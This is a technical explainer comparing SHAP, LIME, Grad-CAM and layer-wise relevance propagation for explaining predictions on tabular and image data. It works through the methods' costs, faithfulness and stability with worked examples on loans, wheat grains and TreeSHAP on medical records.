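# Choosing among SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation for tabular and image data

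## What the four methods do and what each needs from a model

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each takes a trained model and one input and returns an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. All four date from 2015 to 2017.

The methods often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the input's parts and 0 no relation. The methods disagree partly because they measure slightly different things and partly because a method can describe the model poorly. But a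 method first has to run on the model at hand, and many combinations of method and model don't work.

### Columns, pixels and background data

A bank's model might take a loan application as a row of eight columns, such as income, debt, years in the current job and number of dependants, and return a repayment probability of 0.82. An attribution might give income a score of +0.20 and number of dependants +0.01. A loan officer can interpret these scores directly because "income" means the same thing in every row.

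A pixel position has no fixed meaning across images. The same position can show brown fur in a photograph that a network labels "dog" and sky in the next. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and changing one of them will usually barely affect the prediction, because the network responds to patterns across many neighbouring pixels. An explanation of an image therefore has to score larger patches, or show all the pixel scores together as a heatmap and let the viewer group them.

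Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and treat each one as a single part. They give an example of a prediction that this approach can't explain, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent superpixels can account for that label, because the tint covers the whole image.

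A contribution is also measured against a reference value, so the 0.20 that income added is relative to some other income. Most models cannot accept a row with a blank in it, so methods that remove part of the input have to put something in its place. The documentation of the SHAP software library describes taking replacement values from background data, which is a set of reference rows. It suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a summary by clustering for larger ones. For images, the replacement may be grey, a blur or the average of the surrounding pixels.

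The scores depend on the reference, as a toy case from Sarpong and Commey shows. A model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Measured against a reference of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because the first never changed. Both results are valid. A bank that uses all past applicants as background data is asking why this applicant differs from a typical one. A bank that uses only approved applicants is asking a different question and should expect different scores.

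### Four kinds of model and two kinds of pass

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a row through a series of threshold tests. The ensemble's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradients. A fully connected network passes the columns through successive layers, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer.

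Image models usually have other designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records where the filter's pattern occurs. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates them by attention, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others. The common model ViT-B/16, which *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses as a test case, works on a grid of 14 by 14 patches.

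Running a model from input to output is a forward pass. Networks also allow a backward pass, which sends gradients (how much the output would change for a small change in each activation) or some other quantity from the output back towards the input. The number of passes is a better measure of computation than the time taken, because it does not depend on the hardware. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) uses the number of forward passes as its main measure of efficiency for this reason. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest from 5,000 altered inputs, and about 10 minutes for one prediction of Inception, an image network. Those timings are now well out of date, but the same explanations would still need the same number of model calls.

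### The methods in brief

LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts removed or changed, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original input. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. LIME needs only the original model's predictions, not access to its internals.

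SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the parts of the input, and each part's score is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed this score as the common target and gave several ways to estimate it, some for any model and some for particular types.

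Grad-CAM works on one layer of a convolutional network, normally the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heatmap. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) got a 14 by 14 grid from VGG and AlexNet and stretched it to cover the image.

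LRP starts with the output score and redistributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, to the individual pixels or columns. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, keeping the total the same. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined the method by that constraint rather than by one algorithm, so different rules for dividing the score all count as LRP and can give different heatmaps.

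Lundberg and Lee observed that the scores from LIME, SHAP and LRP add up, exactly or approximately, to the model's output or to its distance from a reference value. If the output is a probability, a score of +0.20 for income therefore represents 20 percentage points. Grad-CAM's heatmap values do not add up this way. They can rank regions but do not measure shares of the prediction. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so it loses evidence against the class.

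### Access and cost

The table gives SHAP three rows because its estimators need very different things from a model. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression on sampled coalitions. A coalition is a subset of parts that keep their real values while the rest take background values. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly from the structure of decision trees. Deep SHAP approximates them using a backward pass with special rules.

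| Method | Access needed | Models it runs on | Size of the parts it scores | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions only | Any | Columns; superpixels | One forward pass per altered copy, typically thousands |
| KernelSHAP | Predictions only, plus background data | Any | Columns; superpixels | By default 2,048 coalitions plus two per input part, each combined with every background row |
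| TreeSHAP | The trees' splits and leaf values | Tree ensembles | Columns | No altered copies; work grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth |
| Deep SHAP | Layer internals, plus background data | Neural networks with supported layers | Columns; pixels | About one forward and one backward pass per background example |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps at one layer | Convolutional networks; vision transformers after changes | Cells of a feature map, often 14 by 14 | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
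| LRP | Layer internals: weights and activations throughout | Models that split into layers, with a rule for each type of layer | Columns; pixels | One forward pass and one backward pass through every layer |

A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor and sees only the predictions can use only the methods in the top two rows. A hospital that trained its own convolutional network can use any method in the table except TreeSHAP. Grad-CAM cannot explain a fully connected network's prediction for the loan application, because that network has no spatial feature maps.

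LRP needs the most from a model. The pathology review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that the method is sensitive to the choice of rule, must be adapted to each network and takes more computation than simple gradient methods because relevance has to pass through all the layers. Newer software automates some of this work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that runs over the computation graph, the record of elementary operations behind a prediction. If a step needs a stored activation that is missing, the program postpones the calculation, fetches the value from further down the graph and then finishes the calculation. The paper calls this version "model-agnostic" because it works across architectures, but it still needs the whole graph, so it would not help the bank with the vendor's model.

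How much computation SHAP needs depends on the explainer, and its *API Reference* lists eleven besides the general one that chooses among them. *ProToMEx* (2026) describes SHAP as computationally demanding because it has to consider every combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. That is true of exact enumeration, which has 1,048,576 combinations to consider for 20 columns. KernelSHAP uses 2,088 by default for the same 20 columns. With 100 background rows, the model then has to score 208,800 rows, which is still only a fifth of the number of combinations under exact enumeration, before counting any background rows there. TreeSHAP doesn't send the model any altered rows. The eight-column loan application has only 256 combinations, so even the exact method needs little computation.

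LIME can easily be slower than SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes LIME for this, since it has to sample data and fit a model for each prediction, while the SHAP estimators built for particular model types do not. In the R version of LIME that tidymodels distributes, the defaults are 5,000 altered copies for a table row and 1,000 for an image cut into about 50 superpixels. SHAP's speed depends on the estimator, the number of input parts and the size of the background data.

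### Faithfulness

Scores that are quick to compute are no use if they misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model actually relies on, and a small deletion test can check it. The loan model gave 0.82, with income scored highest and number of dependants near the bottom. Suppose the prediction falls to 0.61 when we replace the applicant's income with the background average, but only to 0.81 when we restore the income and replace the number of dependants instead. Income affected the prediction more, which matches the scores, so the attribution passes. If replacing the number of dependants had caused the larger drop, the scores would be unfaithful, even though it sounds sensible that income should matter.

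The same test works on images, with patches in place of columns. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* masks a vision transformer's patches in order of their scores, in steps of five percentiles, and tracks how the model's confidence changes.

The deletion test has two weaknesses. If the table also holds the applicant's annual tax bill, the model can recover most of the income information from that, so deleting income alone will barely change the prediction even though the model uses it. Deletion also creates odd inputs, such as a row with an average income and an enormous tax bill, or a photo of a dog with grey squares on it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats deletion scores as imperfect because the model was not trained on such inputs, so a drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of what was deleted.

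Selvaraju and colleagues ran a related test on Grad-CAM. They masked patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the network's score changed for each patch, and compared those changes with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.254, against 0.208 for its predecessor CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. That holds for the methods they compared, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak, so the finer ordering of regions in these heatmaps is not very reliable.

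### Localisation and plausibility

Papers on image attribution often report a different quantity, localisation, which is how well the heatmap falls on an object a person has outlined. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the outline. Selvaraju and colleagues used a stricter version that also rewards a method for rejecting classes absent from the picture, and Grad-CAM scored 70.58% against 60.30% for a rival method. However, the person draws the outline without looking inside the network, which may identify the object from other parts of the image.

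*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a public set of brain-tumour images. Earlier work had found that the tumour type in these images can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A heatmap that highlights only the tumour would score well in the pointing game, but it would be wrong if the network was using the rest of the scan.

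A map can localise well even if it has no connection with the model. *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, includes as a control a fixed map that is bright in the centre of the frame for every video, model and class. It still achieved substantial localisation scores, presumably because people tend to film with the subject in the centre. The study also measured how much each method's map changed when the target switched to the runner-up class. The old and new maps had correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 for Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, but below 0.14 for a version of LRP. Maps that hardly change may show where the action is, but they do little to explain why the model preferred one label to another.

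Conversely, a heatmap can highlight the "wrong" place and still correctly show what the network uses, and this case is often the useful one. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. The Grad-CAM maps fell on faces and hairstyles, so they would have scored badly against an outline of a stethoscope. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is decent evidence that the maps had correctly shown what the network was using.

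An explanation's ability to convince people is separate from its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this ability plausibility and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a system that learns from justifications written by people and then writes one for each decision. Its justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when explanations have legal consequences. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that income was the reason when the model had relied on the postcode, the applicant could spend a year earning more and be rejected again.

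## Wheat grains recorded as a table and as X-ray images: LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's predictions, so they can explain a classifier whether its input is a table row or an image. In *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026) used both kinds of input for the same 288 wheat grains of the varieties Canadian, Kama and Rosa. Each grain has an X-ray image and a row of nine measurements, such as area, perimeter, asymmetry and groove length. They trained one network to recognise the variety from the measurements and another to do so from the image. They applied SHAP and LIME to both networks, and Grad-CAM to the image network.

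### How LIME works

Suppose the measurement network gives a grain a 0.9 probability of being Canadian. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues defined it, explains that number in four steps.

1. Alter the input. LIME represents the grain as a string of ones, one for each part, and makes copies in which some of the ones become zeros. For each copy, the 2016 algorithm draws at random how many parts to keep and then which ones, so the copies range from almost intact to almost empty.
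2. Query the model. LIME turns each string back into a row or an image that the model can accept, and records the model's prediction. The number of copies is the query budget.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), which is 1 for an exact copy and falls towards 0 as D grows. The width σ sets how fast it falls.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME finds the linear formula that best predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, and errors on close copies count for more. "Sparse" means that the formula can use at most K parts, so that a person can read it.

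For the last step, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K parts with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then refit those parts by least squares to get the scores. By default, the LIME software library chooses the parts by other rules and fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any.

A linear formula may fit the model badly even close to the grain, so the library also returns R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the formula reproduces. A low R² indicates that the scores describe the model poorly.

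When a linear formula is adequate, LIME can identify the parts of the input that a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average, using 15,000 altered copies per explanation, three times the library's current default for tables.

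### From columns to superpixels

The four steps are the same for a table and an image, but the ones and zeros stand for different things. For a table, the library divides each numerical column into quartiles. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME for tables, defines the resulting feature as 1 if a copy falls in the same quartile as the original row and 0 if it doesn't. If a grain's groove is in the longest quarter, its score for groove length compares being in that quarter with being in any of the other three. A small change in length within the quarter doesn't change the ones and zeros.

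The model still needs an actual length for every copy. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), the library draws one at random from the chosen quartile. The library needs the training table, or summary statistics from it, to locate the quartiles. A bank with a vendor's credit model would therefore need some applicant data as well as the predictions.

LIME's copies of a table row are also less local than the "local" in its name suggests. *Explainability Fact Sheets* notes that binning the columns before sampling produces copies that resemble the whole dataset more than the row's neighbourhood, and that the closeness weights have to compensate. The default kernel width for these weights is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 2.25 for the nine wheat measurements. With the 2016 formula, a copy that falls outside the original quartile in one column has a weight of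 0.82, and a copy that does so in all nine still has a weight of 0.17.

For an image, each one or zero stands for a superpixel, which is a patch of pixels. A zero means the patch is replaced with grey, as in the 2016 version, or with some other fill. Two common algorithms for drawing the patches are SLIC, which groups pixels into compact clusters by colour and position, and Quickshift, which finds dense regions of similar colour and position. Images don't require quartiles, but the choice of patches limits what the explanation can show.

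Superpixels work well when the model relies on something large in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the patches that LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

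LIME can miss a small cue when the patch that contains it also covers its surroundings. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a network that sorts scanned documents, many of which carry an identification code that reveals their class. They compared SLIC patches with boxes that a text-recognition program drew around each piece of text. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, because the SLIC patches had merged the code with the paper around it. The groove of a wheat grain is also narrow, so a patch that covers both the groove and the tissue beside it cannot show which of them mattered.

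### Why two runs of LIME can disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run fits the linear formula to different data. An image with 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵ combinations of present and absent patches, and the library samples 1,000 of them by default. A table row with nine columns has only 512 combinations, but the random values within each quartile still vary between runs.

This matters more when there are more parts. Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME on the same documents with the patches fixed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.432 with Quickshift, 0.792 with SLIC and 0.975 with a 4 by 4 grid. Images cut into more regions needed more altered copies before their rankings settled. A coarse grid is stable partly because LIME has few scores to estimate, but it would put a small code inside a larger patch, as SLIC did. The text boxes separated small codes better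 than SLIC and gave more stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.933.

Other tests found moderate instability. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reported an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings, across ten runs on each of 100 images, again with fixed superpixels. On one table in *ITL-LIME* (2025), the sets of columns that standard LIME selected in different runs had an average overlap of 0.79. Two variants that use real rows instead of randomly generated ones selected the same columns every time.

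Using more copies reduces the problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that the scores for a table row settle around a fixed value once the number of copies is large enough. Setting the library's random seed makes the output repeatable but does not remove the sampling error, because another seed would give different scores. For images, the library has a separate seed for the segmentation program, so two runs without fixed seeds may use different patches. It is worth running LIME with several seeds and relying only on the parts that stay near the top of the ranking.

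### The Shapley value

SHAP starts from the Shapley value rather than a fitted formula. A part's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the parts can be added.

Suppose a simplified wheat classifier uses only groove length (A) and asymmetry (B). It gives a probability of 0.2 that the grain is Canadian when both features are at background values, 0.5 when only groove length has the grain's real value, 0.4 when only asymmetry does, and 0.9 when both do. The real values can be added in two orders, A then B or B then A.

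| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Alone, one measurement would add 0.3 and the other 0.2, or 0.5 in total. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

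With M parts, many orders share the same comparison, so the average can run over coalitions instead. If v(S) is the prediction when only the parts in coalition S have their real values, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Nine measurements have 362,880 orders but only 512 coalitions.

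Lundberg and Lee argued for this definition with a uniqueness proof. They showed that, among explanations that give each part a score and add the scores up, only the Shapley values meet three requirements: the total must equal the prediction, a missing part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every coalition. But the proof doesn't establish what "missing" should mean.

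### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from the same kind of regression that LIME uses. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition, has no penalty for complexity and gives a coalition of size s the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the formula must match those two predictions exactly.

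In the two-column example, the formula therefore has to start at 0.2, and the scores of A and B have to add up to 0.7. The other two coalitions, A alone and B alone, each have a weight of 1/2. Fitting only these two would give A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.2, which is 0.2 short of the required total. Because the weights are equal, least squares splits the missing 0.2 evenly, so the scores are again 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B.

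LIME's weights give different scores. Fitting the same four predictions with the 2016 formula and the library's default width for two columns gives A 0.44 and B 0.34. These add up to 0.78, more than the actual difference of 0.7, and the fitted formula predicts 0.88 for the real grain instead of 0.9. With a much narrower width, the scores approach 0.5 and 0.4, which are the drops in the prediction when only A or only B is removed from the real grain.

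The next table compares the weights for the nine wheat measurements. The LIME weights use the 2016 formula and the default width. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Measurements kept | LIME's weight | KernelSHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 0.17 | Infinite |

LIME gives a copy steadily less weight the further it is from the original. KernelSHAP gives almost empty coalitions as much weight as almost full ones, and with nine measurements, a coalition of one or eight gets 35 times the weight of a coalition of four or five. Coalitions of one or eight isolate the effect of a single measurement, either on its own or when added to the other eight.

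Lundberg and Lee called LIME's choice of weights heuristic and pointed out that it can violate the requirements in their proof. They compared the methods on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 columns and one that used 3 of 100, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than an older sampling method to estimate the Shapley values accurately, and LIME's scores could differ considerably from those values. LIME therefore estimates a different quantity, which is a fault only if the user wants Shapley values.

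They also asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 with only fever or only cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. When both symptoms are present, each has a Shapley value of 1. People's answers across the stories agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, although the participants knew how the simple models worked.

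The SHAP library uses background data as if the columns were independent. Wheat measurements aren't, so some coalitions describe grains that couldn't exist. The alternative is to average predictions over grains that resemble the original in the columns that were kept. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the columns are independent.

KernelSHAP is more repeatable than LIME on small tables. By default, it evaluates up to 2,066 coalitions for nine columns. Only 512 exist, so it can evaluate them all, and its results don't vary between runs once the background data are fixed. For larger inputs, it samples coalitions at random. Since version 0.47, the SHAP library also keeps only ten features by default when it fits the regression. This doesn't affect the nine wheat measurements, but it would drop a column from a table with eleven.

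Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested repeatability on four tables. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 rows, giving LIME and SHAP the same background data and number of samples, and counted how many top-ranked columns kept clearly separate scores across the runs. On the customer-churn and diabetes tables, SHAP's scores were practically identical every time, and LIME never matched SHAP's count on a random forest. LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36% of rows in the heart-disease table and 16% in the mobile-phone table. They warn that a method could return the same wrong scores every time and still pass this test perfectly.

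### Results on the wheat grains and four other datasets

Kuszewska and Charytanowicz timed each explanation and scored its fidelity, which they describe as how well the explanation reflects the model's decision. The best score is 1. Besides the wheat data, they used Iris (four measurements for each of 150 flowers), a red-wine table with eleven chemical properties, handwritten Polish characters, and brain scans with and without tumours. Each cell gives the time in seconds, then the fidelity.

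| Data | Model | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, measurements | One-dimensional convolutional network | Not run | 0.720; 0.671 | 0.138; 0.557 |
| Wheat, X-rays | MobileNetV2 | 0.113; 0.717 | 13.067; 0.898 | 5.76; 0.318 |
| Iris | Random forest | Not run | 0.150; 0.881 | 0.023; 0.961 |
| Red wine | One-dimensional convolutional network | Not run | 3.005; 0.521 | 0.240; 0.350 |
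| Handwriting | Small convolutional network | 0.158; 0.682 | 24.248; 0.725 | 15.692; 0.417 |
| Brain scans | DenseNet121 | 0.468; 0.950 | 28.293; 0.804 | 43.670; 0.781 |

On the wheat measurements, SHAP took about five times as long as LIME and had somewhat higher fidelity. On the X-rays, both took seconds instead of fractions of a second, and the gap in fidelity was much wider because LIME's fell from 0.557 to 0.318 while SHAP's rose. Grad-CAM, which needs no altered copies of the image, was more than 50 times faster than LIME on the X-rays and had more than twice its fidelity.

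The other datasets follow this pattern with two exceptions. LIME was about 15 seconds slower than SHAP on the brain scans and had higher fidelity on Iris. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz conclude that SHAP explains tables more accurately and more consistently than LIME. Their fidelity scores support the accuracy claim on wheat and wine. However, their stability scores, which measure resistance to noise, are slightly higher for LIME on all three tables (0.942 to 0.923 on wheat, for example).

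The classifier changes along with the data format, so the wheat results can't isolate how moving from a table to images affects an explanation method. The network trained on measurements classified 96% of grains correctly, and the image network 86%. The two have different designs, and the image network, MobileNetV2, was pretrained on a large collection of photographs. SHAP's higher fidelity on the X-rays might come from the images, the network or the way the researchers removed parts of the input.

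The timings are even harder to apply to other projects. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz don't report the query budgets or the hardware. They also don't name the SHAP estimator, so it may not have been KernelSHAP. At library defaults, LIME would send the measurement network 5,000 altered rows. KernelSHAP would test about 510 coalitions for each background row, so it would send more rows than LIME with ten background rows and fewer with nine. The order of the two methods on the brain scans could have a similarly simple cause.

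The study also compares the features highlighted by the explanations. For the measurements of one Canadian grain, perimeter, asymmetry and groove length had the largest positive effect. On the X-rays, SHAP marked the outlines of a Canadian and a Kama grain and the groove of a Rosa grain, and LIME marked the central groove. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz see partial agreement between the two kinds of data. This is plausible, but an X-ray of a grain shows little besides an outline and a groove, so a few matching examples are weak evidence. For the Rosa grain, the Grad-CAM map spread beyond the grain, and the network's confidence was only 54.63%. The network may have used the background, or the map may be wrong. Masking the background and rerunning the prediction would help show which.

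### A test in which LIME came out ahead

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) got a different ranking in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs change as expected when its input changes, so it is useful when nobody knows the correct output. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so in different ways. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two tables and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of red-wine quality.

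For 50 test rows, they shifted one column at a time by a fixed amount and measured how far the prediction moved. They then compared how the columns ranked by this movement with how they ranked by LIME and SHAP scores. On California Housing, the average rank correlation was 0.711 for LIME and 0.626 for SHAP. On the wine table, it was 0.313 for LIME and 0.290 for SHAP. Random scores would give about 0, so both methods are informative, but neither ranks the wine columns well.

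The wine table has the same 1,599 red wines that Kuszewska and Charytanowicz used, where SHAP had a clear lead in fidelity. But the two studies trained different models, one to predict a quality class and the other a numerical score, and they tested the explanations differently. The test here shifts one column while the others keep their real values, which is close to what LIME measures when its width is narrow. A Shapley value also counts a column's effect when other columns are missing, which the test doesn't measure, so some of LIME's lead may come from the choice of test. With only two tables and a gap of 0.02 on one of them, the result is a reason to doubt that SHAP is always more faithful, but it is not enough to establish that LIME is.

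The sizes of the scores were less reliable than their order. Spieker and colleagues checked whether the top two columns moved the prediction in roughly the same ratio as their scores, so that a column with twice the score had about twice the effect. On California Housing, the ratios didn't match for 51% of SHAP's explanations and 33% of LIME's. On the wine data, they didn't match for about 70% of each method's explanations.

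LIME also nearly always ranked the same column first, whichever model it explained. The top column differed between two models in about 3% of comparisons on California Housing and less than 1% on wine, against 10% and 12% with SHAP. One column may really dominate in all these models, or LIME's linear fit may hide differences between them. When SHAP showed two models relying on different columns, the shifts usually didn't confirm the difference, so SHAP's greater variety isn't clearly a sign of accuracy either. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open. For someone choosing between two equally accurate models, matching LIME explanations don't prove that the models work in the same way.

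## Boosted trees on medical records: TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP works from the splits and leaf values of the trees, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP work from altered inputs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested it on three sets of medical records in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They trained gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

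| Data | Rows | Columns | What the model predicts | Trees | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 14,407 people | 79 | Risk of death over 20 years | 6,765 | 4 |
| Kidney disease | 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients | 333 | End-stage disease within four years | 2,300 | 5 |
| Hospital procedures | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | Duration | 530 | 10 |

Boosted trees were more accurate than a linear model and a neural network on all three datasets.

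### TreeSHAP against sampling

Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with KernelSHAP and IME, an older sampling method for Shapley values. They made random tables with increasing numbers of columns, trained a 1,000-tree model on each, and ran every method ten times. KernelSHAP and IME needed model calls roughly in proportion to the number of columns to keep the variation between runs at the same level. TreeSHAP ran thousands of times faster and had no variation between runs.

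For the kidney data, they calculated that sampling would take 1.8 days on one processor to give stable scores for the dataset. That is about 14 seconds per visit if it covers every visit. They counted scores as stable if the variation between runs was below 1% of the tenth-largest score. The 1.8 days is a lower limit, since it includes only the time to run the model and assumes a single background row. Scores for the interactions between pairs of columns would take 3.3 years.

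A doctor with one patient could wait 14 seconds, and Lundberg and colleagues accept that model-agnostic methods are often practical for single explanations. The difference in speed matters when explaining whole datasets. In one experiment, they trained a model on the first year of hospital procedures, ran it on the next three, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. They could not see the swap in the model's overall error. When they used TreeSHAP to divide the error among the columns, they could see clearly from the score for room 6 when the swap began. They also used this method to find a real fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed.

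They also compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, and TreeSHAP did best overall. Three are speed, whether the scores add up to the prediction, and a theoretical guarantee, so TreeSHAP does well on them by design. The other 18 track the model's output or accuracy as columns are kept or removed in order of their scores. These are better evidence of faithfulness.

### Following coalitions down a tree

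When a column is missing, the original TreeSHAP follows both branches of any split on that column and weights each branch by the share of training rows that took it.

This example is adapted from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018). A decision tree first splits patients by whether they have a fever, then splits those with a fever by whether they have a cough. It gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. The training data contains equal numbers of patients with both symptoms, only a fever, only a cough and neither. The patient whose score is to be explained has both.

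| Columns kept | Share that reaches the leaf with 80 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 20 |
| Fever | 1/2 | 40 |
| Cough | 1/2 | 40 |
| Both | 1 | 80 |

Whichever symptom comes first adds 20, and the second adds 40. Each symptom's Shapley value is the average of these, 30, and the two values add up to the full rise from 20 to 80.

If we add the patient's age to the table without changing the tree, there are eight coalitions instead of four, but keeping or removing age never changes the share that reaches a leaf. Age therefore scores zero, and the other scores stay the same. In the kidney model, no path tests more than five of the 333 columns, so at least 328 columns are irrelevant to any given leaf.

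TreeSHAP uses this fact to avoid listing the coalitions. As it moves down a path, it keeps a running total, for each coalition size, of the share of coalitions that follow that path. The totals are separate because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. At the leaf, it removes one column at a time from the totals to find that column's score.

For fever, this leaves only the cough test. Half the weight passes that test if cough is missing and all of it passes if cough is present, for an average of 3/4. Keeping fever raises the share that passes the fever split from 1/2 to 1. The leaf therefore adds 80 × 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) = 30 to fever's score. The other leaves have a value of 0, so they add nothing. For an ensemble, TreeSHAP adds up the scores from all the trees.

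An older shortcut by Saabas follows only the patient's path through the tree and credits each column with the change in the average prediction at its split. It gives fever 20 and cough 40, because fever comes first in the tree. Suppose a new model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and its tree tests cough first. The shortcut now gives cough 25, down from 40, although cough now has a larger effect on the prediction. TreeSHAP raises cough's score from 30 to 35 and leaves fever's at 30.

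### The number of steps

Let T be the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the depth and M the number of columns. Direct enumeration goes through every tree for every coalition of columns, so its running time grows as TL·2^M. TreeSHAP removes up to D columns at each leaf, in up to D steps each, so its running time grows as TLD².

For 500 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, TreeSHAP needs about 500 × 64 × 6² = 1.15 million elementary steps per row, regardless of the number of columns. Direct enumeration would need about 34 billion steps for 20 columns and 2 × 10²⁸ for the 79 columns of the mortality data.

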